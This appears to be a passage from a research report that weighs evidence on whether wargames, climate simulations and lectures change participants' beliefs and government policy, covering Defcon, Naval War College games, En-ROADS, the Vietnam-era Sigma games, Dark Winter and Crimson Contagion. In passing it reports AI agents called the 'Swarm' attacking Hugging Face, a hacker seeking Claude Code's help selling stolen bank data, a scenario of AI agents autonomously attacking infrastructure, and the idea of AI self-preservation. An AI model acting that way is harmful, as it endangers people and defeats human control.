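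Incidents in 2026 also make the subject less hypothetical than it was for RAND's players in the 1990s. Kokotajlo told the senators that roughly a thousand AI agents, calling themselves the "Swarm", attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. In South Korea, a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. The security firm CrowdStrike described that campaign, which included reported breaches at two banks.

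Neither attack is known to have cut off power, water or access to money, so they support preparing for theft and intrusion much more than for the blackout the executives imagine. A bank, a regulator and the companies whose models the hacker used could rehearse the South Korean case without a forecast, working out who would have noticed the attack first and whom they would have called.

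## Before-and-after measurements of belief change

Researchers have asked players the same questions before and after games about nuclear war, naval battles and climate change. Nobody seems to have published before-and-after answers from a role-playing exercise on advanced AI, although some studies have measured how people respond to arguments about its dangers. Most of the measured changes are modest. In the one experiment that randomly assigned people to play a game or read about the same subject, the readers' answers changed at least as much as the players' did.

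Many of these studies report changes in belief in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. After a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, the average participant gives the answer that someone at about the 62nd percentile gave before.

### A nuclear war game against a folder of articles

Defcon is a commercial computer game about nuclear war. Players place missile silos, radar stations and fleets on a dark map of the world, and when a countdown ends they fire at one another's cities. Each hit produces a silent white flash and a count of the dead in millions, while a woman cries faintly in the background.

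In *Education from inside the bunker*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 university students to play the game Defcon or read news articles on nuclear warfare. The 68 players spent 60 to 75 minutes playing, and the 73 readers spent 45 minutes with 15 recent articles. Before and after, the students rated 12 statements on a five-point scale. The researchers added up each student's ratings, and a higher total was meant to show more negative attitudes to nuclear war and technology.

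| Measure | Readers before | Readers after | Players before | Players after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 35.9 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| "I imagine that there will be a nuclear war in the next 10 years" | 2.92 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 2.76 |
| "I don't think that I would survive a nuclear war" | 3.63 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| "I worry a lot about nuclear war" | 3.07 | 2.51 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Canada should not supply other countries with nuclear power plants | 2.41 | 3.90 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

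The players' total rose by nearly half a standard deviation, but the readers' total rose by more. Without the readers for comparison, the game would have looked like a clear success. Waddington and colleagues report the difference between the groups as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but the test result they print, F(1,126) = 2.04, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six if the game and the articles worked equally well. Most of the gap also comes from the question about exporting power plants, which has little to do with nuclear war.

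The second questionnaire reworded the statements so that students would not simply repeat their earlier answers. New wording can change an answer by itself, so the changes are harder to interpret. For example, students who read articles about nuclear war for 45 minutes reported worrying much less about it, yet feeling more depressed by the possibility. The two groups can still be compared, because students were randomly assigned and both groups saw the same new wording, but the size of either group's change is uncertain.

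Readers came to think a nuclear war within ten years was more likely, while players came to think it was slightly less likely and became more pessimistic about surviving one. Waddington and colleagues suggest that seeing how complete the destruction would be led players to conclude that governments would avoid such a war. This explanation is possible, but the differences are small, and among 12 statements, one or two could differ by chance.

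Some students did not think they could learn anything about the world from the game. One of the 20 players interviewed said that "from the game you cannot make assumptions that nuclear war will be possible". Students who often played video games gained only about half a point after playing Defcon, while frequent gamers in the reading group gained three and a half. Officials who have taken part in many crisis exercises might respond less to the next one for similar reasons, though nobody has tested this.

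### Naval officers refight Leyte Gulf

The US Naval War College, which teaches mid-career and senior officers, has a game called War at Sea. Red and blue teams plan and fight a historical battle, such as Leyte Gulf in 1944 or the Falklands in 1982, with dice, a map and umpires. Instructors could choose whether to use the game, which allowed Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, to compare officers who played with those who didn't. About half of 17 seminars played, and the rest studied the same material through reading, lectures and discussion.

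The share of students in the playing seminars who put activities such as wargames among their three preferred ways of learning rose from 40 percent (14 of 35) before the course to 77 percent afterwards. The preferences of students in the other seminars barely changed. In an earlier article, Rosen and Kerr also compared answers to factual test questions about Leyte Gulf and found that only the students who played showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge.

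The knowledge result is more useful than the preference result, because a test can show whether students know more, while a preference for games mostly shows that they enjoyed one. But the game added two seminars, about six hours, to the usual case study, so the players may have learned more because they spent longer on the battle. Instructors who chose the game may also have been more enthusiastic teachers, which would have helped everyone in their seminars.

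All 35 players filled in the second survey, but only 27 of the 63 other students did. Rosen and Kerr found that those who dropped out had expressed much the same preferences in the first survey as those who stayed, but what the dropouts thought at the end is unknown.

Asking students how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. Rosen and Kerr cite an experiment in a Harvard physics course in which students thought they had learned less from active classes than from lectures, although tests showed they had learned more. The naval officers rated the debrief as less valuable than preparing for the exercise or playing it, while most research on teaching games attributes much of the learning to the debrief. A survey taken only after the debrief can't show whether the officers or the researchers are wrong.

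War at Sea was so successful that the department now requires every seminar to use a wargame. Researchers can therefore no longer compare seminars with and without one.

### Climate negotiations with a computer model

The largest body of evidence comes from two climate simulations that university researchers developed with the nonprofit Climate Interactive. In World Climate, participants play negotiators for six countries or blocs, such as China, the European Union and "other developing nations". They make speeches, bargain and pledge emissions cuts. A facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model, which immediately shows the expected warming. The first pledges usually fall well short of the goal, which surprises the players, and they negotiate again.

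Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed participants in 39 sessions in eight countries. The sessions lasted from 90 minutes to three hours, and 2,042 people took part, from schoolchildren to executives.

| What the surveys measured | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Sense of urgency | 0.38 |
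| Knowledge of climate impacts | 0.35 |
| Understanding of how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.35 |
| Intention to act | 0.28 |
| Knowledge that humans are the main cause | 0.27 |
| Hope | 0.20 |

The share of participants who understood how carbon dioxide accumulates rose from 33 to 50 percent. Participants became more accurate as well as more confident, since the computer model reproduces climate records going back to 1850. Designers of a game about nuclear escalation or an AI takeover have no such record to check their rules against.

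The participants whose sense of urgency grew most also tended to report the largest increases in their intention to act, while gains in knowledge showed no such link. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to motivate people with a simulation, but an alarming exercise might motivate them just as well if its facts were wrong.

Only 42 percent of participants supplied usable surveys, and in one session only 12 percent did. The study had no comparison group, and each session also included a presentation on climate science and a long discussion, so a good lecture might have produced some of the same gains. Participants who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as the others, which suggests that the simulation also worked on people who didn't already agree with its message.

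En-ROADS, a sister model, lets users test policies such as carbon pricing, subsidies and tree planting. In *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied 1,246 people who took part in a role-play built on the model. The researchers found gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted six months, far longer than most studies of games follow their players. Only a comparison with similar people who had not played could show how much of a lasting gain came from the simulation.

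Of the participants in these studies, the 949 leaders in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) are the closest to the officials in nuclear and AI exercises. The 37 sessions included members of Congress, mayors, foreign service officers and executives, according to MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026). Afterwards the leaders were better at telling effective policies from popular but weak ones. For example, they gave more credit to carbon pricing and efficient buildings and less to planting trees. They also said climate change mattered more to them personally and that they felt more able to do something about it.

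Only about 290 of the 949 leaders completed both surveys. The busiest and least interested probably answered least often, and they may have changed less. If those who answered gained 0.3 standard deviations and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain for the whole group would be about 0.09. The researchers also interviewed 42 participants, most of whom said they had taken or planned some action, such as setting an internal carbon price. These accounts are self-reported, and participants may have overstated their plans when talking to the person who ran the workshop.

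Another study avoids this problem by looking at what policymakers say in public. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compares almost 1.7 million tweets from 140 policymakers who had used the simulator and 447 who had not. Users tweeted more about the urgency and scale of climate change afterwards. The result on urgency and scale held in a stricter analysis that compared policymakers' tweets with their own earlier ones and allowed for months when everyone was talking about the climate. This analysis was needed because the policymakers who chose to attend tended to tweet more about climate anyway, which could have explained the whole difference between the two groups.

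This is the best evidence that a simulation affected what serving policymakers did. It can't rule out that they signed up because they were already becoming more interested, and a politician can tweet about a subject without having changed any belief about it. *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* describes a broader test that compares leaders' speeches, interviews and legislative work in the year before a workshop and the year after. More than 120 members of Congress had taken part by the time of that paper.

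### Arguments about AI, with and without experts

The closest AI exercises have come to measuring belief change is recording what players said afterwards. In September 2025, 19 leaders of animal welfare groups met in Warsaw for a three-hour game adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that one participant said the game had "updated my view that we have a rapidly closing window of opportunity" to help animals. Most AI exercises have published nothing this specific about players' beliefs. But the organizers chose the players for their influence and sent the feedback form only after the game.

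Better measurements exist for lectures and reading. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the anonymous surveys of 89 people who responded both before and after the event.

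In the surveys, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer.

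| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' beliefs changed most, as expected if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and the hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. RAND sought out officials interested in AI policy, so its players may resemble the people in the third row of the table more than those in the first.

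The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 percent. Some grew more confident without changing their estimate, so for them the event confirmed what they already thought. Larger changes in estimates were linked to growing confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine belief updating. The link could also come from hearing a confident speaker, since Soares argued one side and nobody of equal standing argued the other.

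AI experts changed their views less in an earlier experiment. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave each of 111 experts one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their ratings did not change significantly.

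In the survey, 63 percent of these experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. So unfamiliarity with the arguments does not by itself make people easy to persuade. A short text on a screen is also a much weaker influence than an evening in a full lecture hall. With fewer than 30 people per text, Field could have missed a moderate difference between the texts.

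The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested the effect of argument over a much longer period. From June to October 2022, 169 people exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuasive ones. About half were specialists on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were forecasters with excellent records. Neither side had persuaded the other by the end, when the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent and the median forecaster put it at about 0.4 percent.

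The evidence doesn't yet show that games change beliefs where argument fails, though organizers might say they do because players experience a problem instead of hearing about it. The forecasters had months to form careful opinions and defend them in writing, while World Climate's participants included teenagers learning basic facts. A fair comparison would give similar people the same subject for the same amount of time. Only the Defcon experiment came close to doing this.

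### Other explanations for a changed answer

After a two-hour exercise about a rogue AI, participants can guess which answers the organizers want. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, and anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it. Waddington's team told volunteers only that the study concerned violence and learning, which made it harder for them to guess the desired answers. Officials will always know that an AI exercise is about AI, but a separate organization can ask the questions to reduce the pressure.

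Self-selection can bias results in either direction. People who choose to attend may be readier to change their minds, but they may also already hold the view being measured. At Harvard, 93 percent agreed before the talk that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, so even an excellent exercise could not have raised agreement by much. The same exercise might have had a large effect on skeptical budget officials.

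Most of these studies surveyed people on the same day or within a few days. Alarm may fade by the following week, so an immediate survey can make an exercise look more powerful than it is. But it can also miss a game's main advantage, which is better retention. Rosen and Kerr cite a comparison in which students learned equally well at first from a lecture and a simulation, but only the simulation group still remembered the material later.

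Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, whether or not the person has learned anything about it. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner better chances. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes it come to mind more easily. Writing a decision memo set on the second day of a robot insurgency requires imagining the event much more thoroughly than Carroll's subjects had to imagine an election night.

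Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In a later experiment, when a disease's symptoms were hard to picture, people judged the disease less likely after trying to imagine catching it. Many Defcon players said they felt detached from the deaths on their screens. If they found a real nuclear war hard to picture, this could help explain why they thought one less likely after playing.

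### How many people a good test needs

A test comparing an exercise with a briefing must include enough people to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the organizers hope to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups, about the size of the gains in World Climate. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want at least an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for the size of each group:

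2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 175

This assumes that everyone answers independently. Players in the same session don't, because they hear the same facilitator and the same persuasive colleague. If a player's answer has a correlation of 0.1 with those of the others in the session, about a tenth of the variation in answers comes from which session people attended. For sessions of 12, the required number grows by this factor:

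1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

Each group then needs about 368 people, or 31 sessions. The whole test needs 62 sessions and more than 700 people.

| Situation | People needed per group | Sessions of 12 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers independently | 175 | – |
| Players in a session influence each other | 368 | 31 |
| Same, and earlier answers predict later ones well | About 190 | 16 |
| Players influence each other, but only a third answer both surveys | About 230 who answer | About 57 |

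The third row shows the benefit of surveying people before the exercise. If their earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, the earlier answers explain about half of the variation in the later ones, which roughly halves the number of people required. The last row shows the effect of missing surveys. When only four players in each session answer, the organizers have to run almost twice as many sessions, and they still don't know what the other players thought.

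Few existing studies come near these numbers. The Defcon experiment could reliably detect only a difference of almost half a standard deviation, so the game may have been somewhat better or worse than the articles. If RAND had turned two of its four Robot Insurgency runs into briefings, it could have detected only a difference of more than one standard deviation, much larger than any effect in World Climate. A single exercise for a dozen officials can't show a typical effect, however carefully the organizers survey them.

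RAND's program as a whole had nearly enough seats for the larger test, with about 700 across the 52 sessions that Girven counted in the first year. But it was short of officials, who filled only about a third of the seats in Robot Insurgency.

### A trial with officials

A feasible trial could run 48 two-hour sessions of 12 people each, 576 people in total, and randomly assign 16 sessions to each of three groups. This would take less playing time than RAND's first year. Recruiting through war colleges, civil service training courses and allied governments would bring in officials who would never sign up for an evening on AI, because their course would require them to attend. The Naval War College has already gotten every member of a playing seminar to return a survey.

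The first group would play Robot Insurgency as it stands, learning in the second turn that AI agents acting alone carried out the attack. The second group would play the same first turn, but then learn that a foreign government was responsible. The third group would get a briefing with the same facts about AI and the same time for questions and discussion, but would not play roles or make decisions.

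Comparing the players with the third group, which only gets a briefing, would show whether playing the exercise adds anything to a briefing. An unrelated game could also serve as a control. In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, British respondents played either an interactive story about their future in a changing climate or a placebo game. Of those who played the climate story, 72 percent imagined their future selves, but so did 49 percent of the placebo group. Without the placebo group, it would not have been clear how many people might have done so anyway. For busy officials, though, a briefing is a better use of time than an unrelated game. The third group could also play the exercise after the last survey, so that no agency feels it sent its staff for nothing.

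Comparing the first two groups would measure how much the scenario writer's choice of ending changes players' beliefs. If each group came to think its own scripted ending was more likely in reality, the probable cause would be having imagined it, and organizers could roughly estimate how much of any change in belief came from imagination.

Two weeks before the session, an outside research group would ask all participants questions, then repeat them in the same words at the end of play, after the debrief and six months later. Surveying players before the debrief would distinguish between their own conclusions from the game and what the facilitator told them it meant. Officials could use a private code instead of their names, and neither their employers nor the facilitators would see individual answers.

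Some questions should have answers that the researchers can look up, such as who has the legal authority to order a data center to shut down. Others should ask for the probability that an event will happen within the six months, such as a government publicly blaming an AI agent for an attack on a power grid. The researchers can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, an official who gave it 70 percent scores 0.49, and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.04. With a dozen such questions and several hundred officials, the scores would show whether the players had become better judges of AI or only more worried about it.

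The surveys should include a few questions about dangers that are not part of the exercise, such as earthquakes. If players also came to fear those more, the session probably made them anxious in general. The researchers should also publish their main question and method of analysis before the first session, because with three groups, four surveys and dozens of questions, some impressive result will turn up by chance.

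Officials may object to having their opinions on record, and agencies may not want to learn that a popular exercise has no effect. A smaller first stage of six or eight sessions in a training course could deal with both worries. It would be too small to measure the effect, but it would show how many officials answer the later surveys, how similar answers are within a session, and how well the first answers predict the later ones. The calculation above uses guesses for all three, and each could double or halve the size of the full trial.

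## From changed minds to changed policy

An official who leaves an exercise with a new belief still has to get the government to act on it. Other people must accept that the result applies to the real world, and at least one of them must have the authority to change a plan or a budget. The proposal then has to compete with electoral concerns, rival agencies and existing policies that officials don't want to give up. The Pentagon's Sigma games on Vietnam are a well-documented example of this process failing. The players were senior and their warnings were largely right, but the United States went to war anyway.

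### Bombing North Vietnam on paper

In early 1964 South Vietnam was losing its war against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, head of policy planning at the State Department, argued that the United States could stop the insurgency by threatening to bomb the North. He reasoned that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, now had factories to protect and was "no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose". Other officials developed this idea into a strategy of graduated pressure, in which the bombing would start lightly and grow heavier until the North gave in.

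In March a small group of intelligence officers from several agencies studied Rostow's plan and concluded that it would not work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then tested it in a game. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third China. The control team had no fixed rules for deciding what each air raid achieved, so it used its own judgment.

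Most of the April players were lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank, and more senior officials joined them to review the results. The scenario covered politics as well as combat. In it, Ho flew to New York, addressed the United Nations in fluent English and held up pictures of bombed civilians, some of them faked.

The blue team bombed the North, and the red team responded by sending more troops into the South. By the end, the blue team could either expand the war and risk a Chinese intervention like the one in Korea, or back down and lose credibility.

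The Joint Chiefs repeated the test in September as Sigma II-64, this time mostly with senior officials. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force; and Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense. Blue again raised the pressure step by step and watched for signs that the North was calling off its offensive, but Viet Cong attacks increased. Robert Myers, a CIA officer who took part, concluded that sending up to five American divisions "would not materially change the situation".

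Some of the forecasts were accurate. In the September game, the officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and President Johnson sent them on 8 March. The players also foresaw large protests at home and a commitment of as many as 500,000 troops, which the United States reached by the end of 1967, according to the Hoover Institution.

Matching the date of the Marine landing was partly luck, and officials were already discussing large deployments. The repeated failure of bombing in the games is more convincing. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the blue team relied on air attacks throughout the Sigma series and that these never worked. In the first Sigma game, which was about Laos in 1962, the red team explained that it meant to win "even though it might take years", while blue seemed to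 want only to avoid losing.

Schneider doesn't think this accuracy proves that Johnson's advisers should have believed the games. The control team had to guess how much punishment the North would accept and how Americans would react to a long war. It guessed right, but she suggests in a Hoover Institution (2024) interview that this may have been luck. The same agency ran every game, so a mistaken assumption could also have produced the same result each time.

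### Players who disputed the referees

Harold Ford, a CIA officer who played in April, was present when the senior officials discussed the result. In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, he recalls that LeMay "furiously charged that the game had been rigged". LeMay and other critics thought the control team had given too little weight to airpower. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, complained that the games put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage, and Bundy found the results too pessimistic.

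LeMay had a reasonable complaint about the design, since he wanted to bomb the North heavily from the start and the games mostly tested graduated pressure. He could accept everything that happened in them and still conclude that blue had bombed too gently. The historian Mark Moyar similarly argued at a panel recorded in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) that the games should also have tested much heavier bombing and an invasion of the North. He points out that the North agreed to peace after the heavy bombing of 1972. But that agreement left North Vietnamese troops in the South, which fell in 1975, so it is weak evidence that LeMay's approach would have won in 1965.

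Ford objected to the game for nearly the opposite reason. He and a colleague wrote to the CIA's director, John McCone, that many players had too easily assumed that bombing would weaken the North's support for the war. They also thought the game understated opposition from Congress, the public and other countries. Because referees had decided the results by judgment, anyone who disliked the outcome could blame them. The control team could have replayed the moves with LeMay's own estimates of bomb damage. If blue had still failed, LeMay would have found the result harder to dismiss.

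Schneider and Ganz write that the games reduced the confidence of both McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, in strategic bombing and escalation. The evidence is stronger for Ball. A few weeks after the April game, he asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a game had just shown "the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But after the Second World War, Ball had studied the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany, so the game probably strengthened a doubt he already had.

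McCone's record fits the claim poorly. According to Ford's later history for the CIA, McCone "hated all war games" and attended only one session in September. On 25 May 1964, less than seven weeks after the first game, he wrote that air attacks would be more decisive than ground troops and might settle the war. In April 1965 he urged the Johnson administration to bomb harder. McCone did doubt that small raids would work, but that put him closer to LeMay than to Ball.

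### What Johnson heard

Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson. Johnson's advisers withheld a similar warning from him. In November 1964 a working group under William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, drew up options for attacking the North. Its intelligence officers judged that bombing would probably fail, because most North Vietnamese lived in farming villages that could feed themselves. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy did not mention these doubts when Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, and the group's final report left them out too.

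Officials were also slow to discuss Ball's objections. On 5 October he sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a long memorandum against escalation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the memorandum dates its first formal discussion to 7 November, four days after Johnson won the presidential election. The note adds that William Bundy remembered Johnson asking for the memorandum at a meeting on 3 October, although neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book lists such a meeting. If William Bundy was right, Johnson had wanted to hear the case against escalation.

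Johnson had reached the games' main conclusion without them. On 30 December he cabled his ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He thought the answer was a larger American force on the ground. Of the games' findings, he therefore most needed to hear Myers's judgment that five divisions would make little difference.

Even a clear warning might not have stopped Johnson. In January 1966, during a pause in the bombing, Ball told him in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that bombing the North "cannot win the war, only enlarge it". Johnson resumed the bombing within days. The argument was not enough to stop him, but by then he had many troops to protect and his reputation was at stake, so his decision doesn't show how he would have responded to the same advice in 1964.

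Moyar argues that Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought withdrawal would be worse. In March 1964, Johnson's government had made the domino theory official policy, which held that if South Vietnam became communist, most of Southeast Asia would follow. In June the CIA's Board of National Estimates replied that probably no country except Cambodia would fall quickly. As Schneider pointed out at the panel, most of the Sigma games took the theory for granted. Players therefore learned about the harms of fighting but nothing about the consequences of withdrawal, so an official could believe every warning about the war and still support it.

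### Elections, rivalries and timing

Johnson's political calendar was also an obstacle to turning the games' lessons into policy. *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official history for the Joint Chiefs (Poole and Andrade 2013), reports that he told the chiefs in March 1964 that basic decisions had to wait until after the November election. He discussed national security with McNamara, Rusk and McGeorge Bundy at regular Tuesday lunches. He did not invite the chiefs, and the chairman did not become a regular guest until late 1967.

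The chiefs disagreed about what to do. LeMay and the head of the Marine Corps wanted to expand the war immediately, while the other three saw no reason yet for a new plan. McNamara therefore did not have to address the question.

Schneider suspects that senior officials spent so much time on games whose results they were going to ignore because the games gave an outlet to people who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act. William Bundy later described the government's planning in the spring of 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for such people, a phrase the historian H. R. McMaster quotes in his book on Johnson and the chiefs. Schneider's explanation would also explain why the chiefs were kept busy with games but excluded from the lunches. But Bundy was describing the planning in general, and Schneider cites no document from 1964 that gives this as the reason for playing.

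The debate was settled on 7 February 1965, when the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at Pleiku while McGeorge Bundy was visiting Vietnam. Bundy immediately recommended strikes on North Vietnam. He and his colleagues had drafted that recommendation the day before, and one of them later said they had been waiting for something "very dramatic" to justify it. Sustained bombing began on 2 March.

The next game on escalation came too late to affect Johnson's decision to send more troops. It began on 26 July 1965, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. Johnson had held his main meetings on the question on 21 and 22 July, and he announced his decision on 28 July, while the game was still under way. The organizers had scheduled several hours to present the results to senior officials but got 30 minutes.

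Schneider thinks games have the most influence when officials have not yet made up their minds. This explains the response to the Vietnam games better than the dispute over referees or the missing report to Johnson does. Those two problems made the games' warnings easier to ignore, but by 1964 the most powerful officials already believed that losing South Vietnam was unacceptable, and the games gave them no reason to think otherwise.

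Playing a game early also has a drawback, because the people who later need its lesson may not have played. In the 1990s General Anthony Zinni ran Desert Crossing, a game about Iraq after an American invasion, and the players concluded that rebuilding the country would be long and difficult. The administration that invaded in 2003 made little use of their findings.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

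Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise on a smallpox attack, often gets credit for changing American policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and its partners held it on 22 and 23 June at Andrews Air Force Base. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in three states when the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. Within two simulated weeks the disease had reached 25 states and killed about 1,000 people, and the vaccine was running out.

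Nunn and Keating described the exercise to Congress the next month. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, has said he briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on it on 20 September. On 28 November the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million.

By then al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September, and someone had mailed anthrax to news organizations and senators, killing five. These attacks probably did more than the exercise to make Congress and the White House willing to spend so much on biodefense. The government had also ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before Dark Winter, so officials already knew that the stockpile was too small.

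Dark Winter most plausibly influenced which disease the government prepared for. Unlike smallpox, anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. After an anthrax attack, officials would naturally buy antibiotics and anthrax vaccine, but they also bought enough smallpox vaccine for most of the country. The exercise's vivid account of a smallpox epidemic may help explain that purchase, as may intelligence reports about foreign smallpox programs.

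The scenario may also have made smallpox look harder to control than it is. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, while some later studies of past outbreaks gave much lower figures. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and offer the vaccine to health workers. The government hoped for about 500,000 civilian volunteers, but fewer than 40,000 came forward. Many hospitals and health workers judged that the vaccine's known side effects outweighed its protection against an attack that might never come.

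### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) organized Crimson Contagion in 2019 to test the government's response to an influenza pandemic. The City of Chicago (2019) lists four stages. HHS staff held a tabletop exercise in January, and officials from Chicago and Illinois held one in April. Federal agencies, including the National Security Council, discussed the scenario in May. The main exercise, from 13 to 16 August, brought in local, state and federal agencies, companies and nonprofits.

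In the scenario, air travelers carried a new flu virus from China around the world. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days later. By then, officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020).

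HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and the final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January. The final report's key findings begin with legal authority, funding and planning. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons before COVID-19 arrived.

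Unlike in Sigma, HHS ran the exercise itself and described the problems it found in its own report. But it needed Congress to give it new legal powers and more money, and it needed other agencies to accept a clear division of responsibilities.

HHS also had very little time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December 2019, 136 days after the main exercise ended and before the date on HHS's final report. Even with a willing Congress, the government could hardly have passed a budget, signed contracts and filled warehouses by then. Officials could have taken cheaper steps in that time, such as deciding which agency would lead and giving every state the same instructions for requesting supplies.

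Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the government as a whole. The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that officials and experts had warned about poor pandemic planning "for decades". The staff were judging a Republican administration, but their criticism also applies to earlier administrations of both parties. If these warnings were well known, Crimson Contagion mainly confirmed them. It gave officials a more detailed list of problems but no more power to fix them.

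The White House told the New York Times that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on better flu vaccines. President Trump signed the order on 19 September 2019, a month after the main exercise. Such orders usually take longer than that to prepare, so work on it had probably begun earlier. The order dealt with vaccine technology and did little about who was in charge or where hospitals would get masks.

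### How long policy took

If exercises speed up learning, policy should change sooner after an exercise than it would have without one. Nobody can observe how long the change would have taken without the exercise, but the dates at least show how fast governments moved. The table also includes four real crises for comparison.

| Event | Policy that followed | Months | What else was pushing the same way |
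|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's briefing, November 1958 | Targeting concept for the first SIOP, February 1960 | 15 | The military's need for a single plan |
| Kennedy's SIOP briefing, September 1961 | SIOP-63, August 1962 | 11 | A review that began in March 1961 |
| Sigma I, April 1964 | None in line with the result | – | – |
| Nixon's SIOP briefing, January 1969 | Order for limited options, January 1974 | 60 | Doubts about the credibility of American threats |
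| Nifty Nugget, October 1978 | Presidential Directive 59, July 1980 | 21 | Carter's dissatisfaction with earlier reforms |
| Ivy League 82 and related exercises, March 1982 | Order on wartime government, September 1982 | 6 | Work that began under Carter |
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Smallpox vaccine order, November 2001 | 5 | An earlier vaccine order and the attacks of 2001 |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | Order on flu vaccines, September 2019 | 1 | Existing concern about flu vaccines |
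| *Crisis:* Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 | Earlier proposals for emergency communications |
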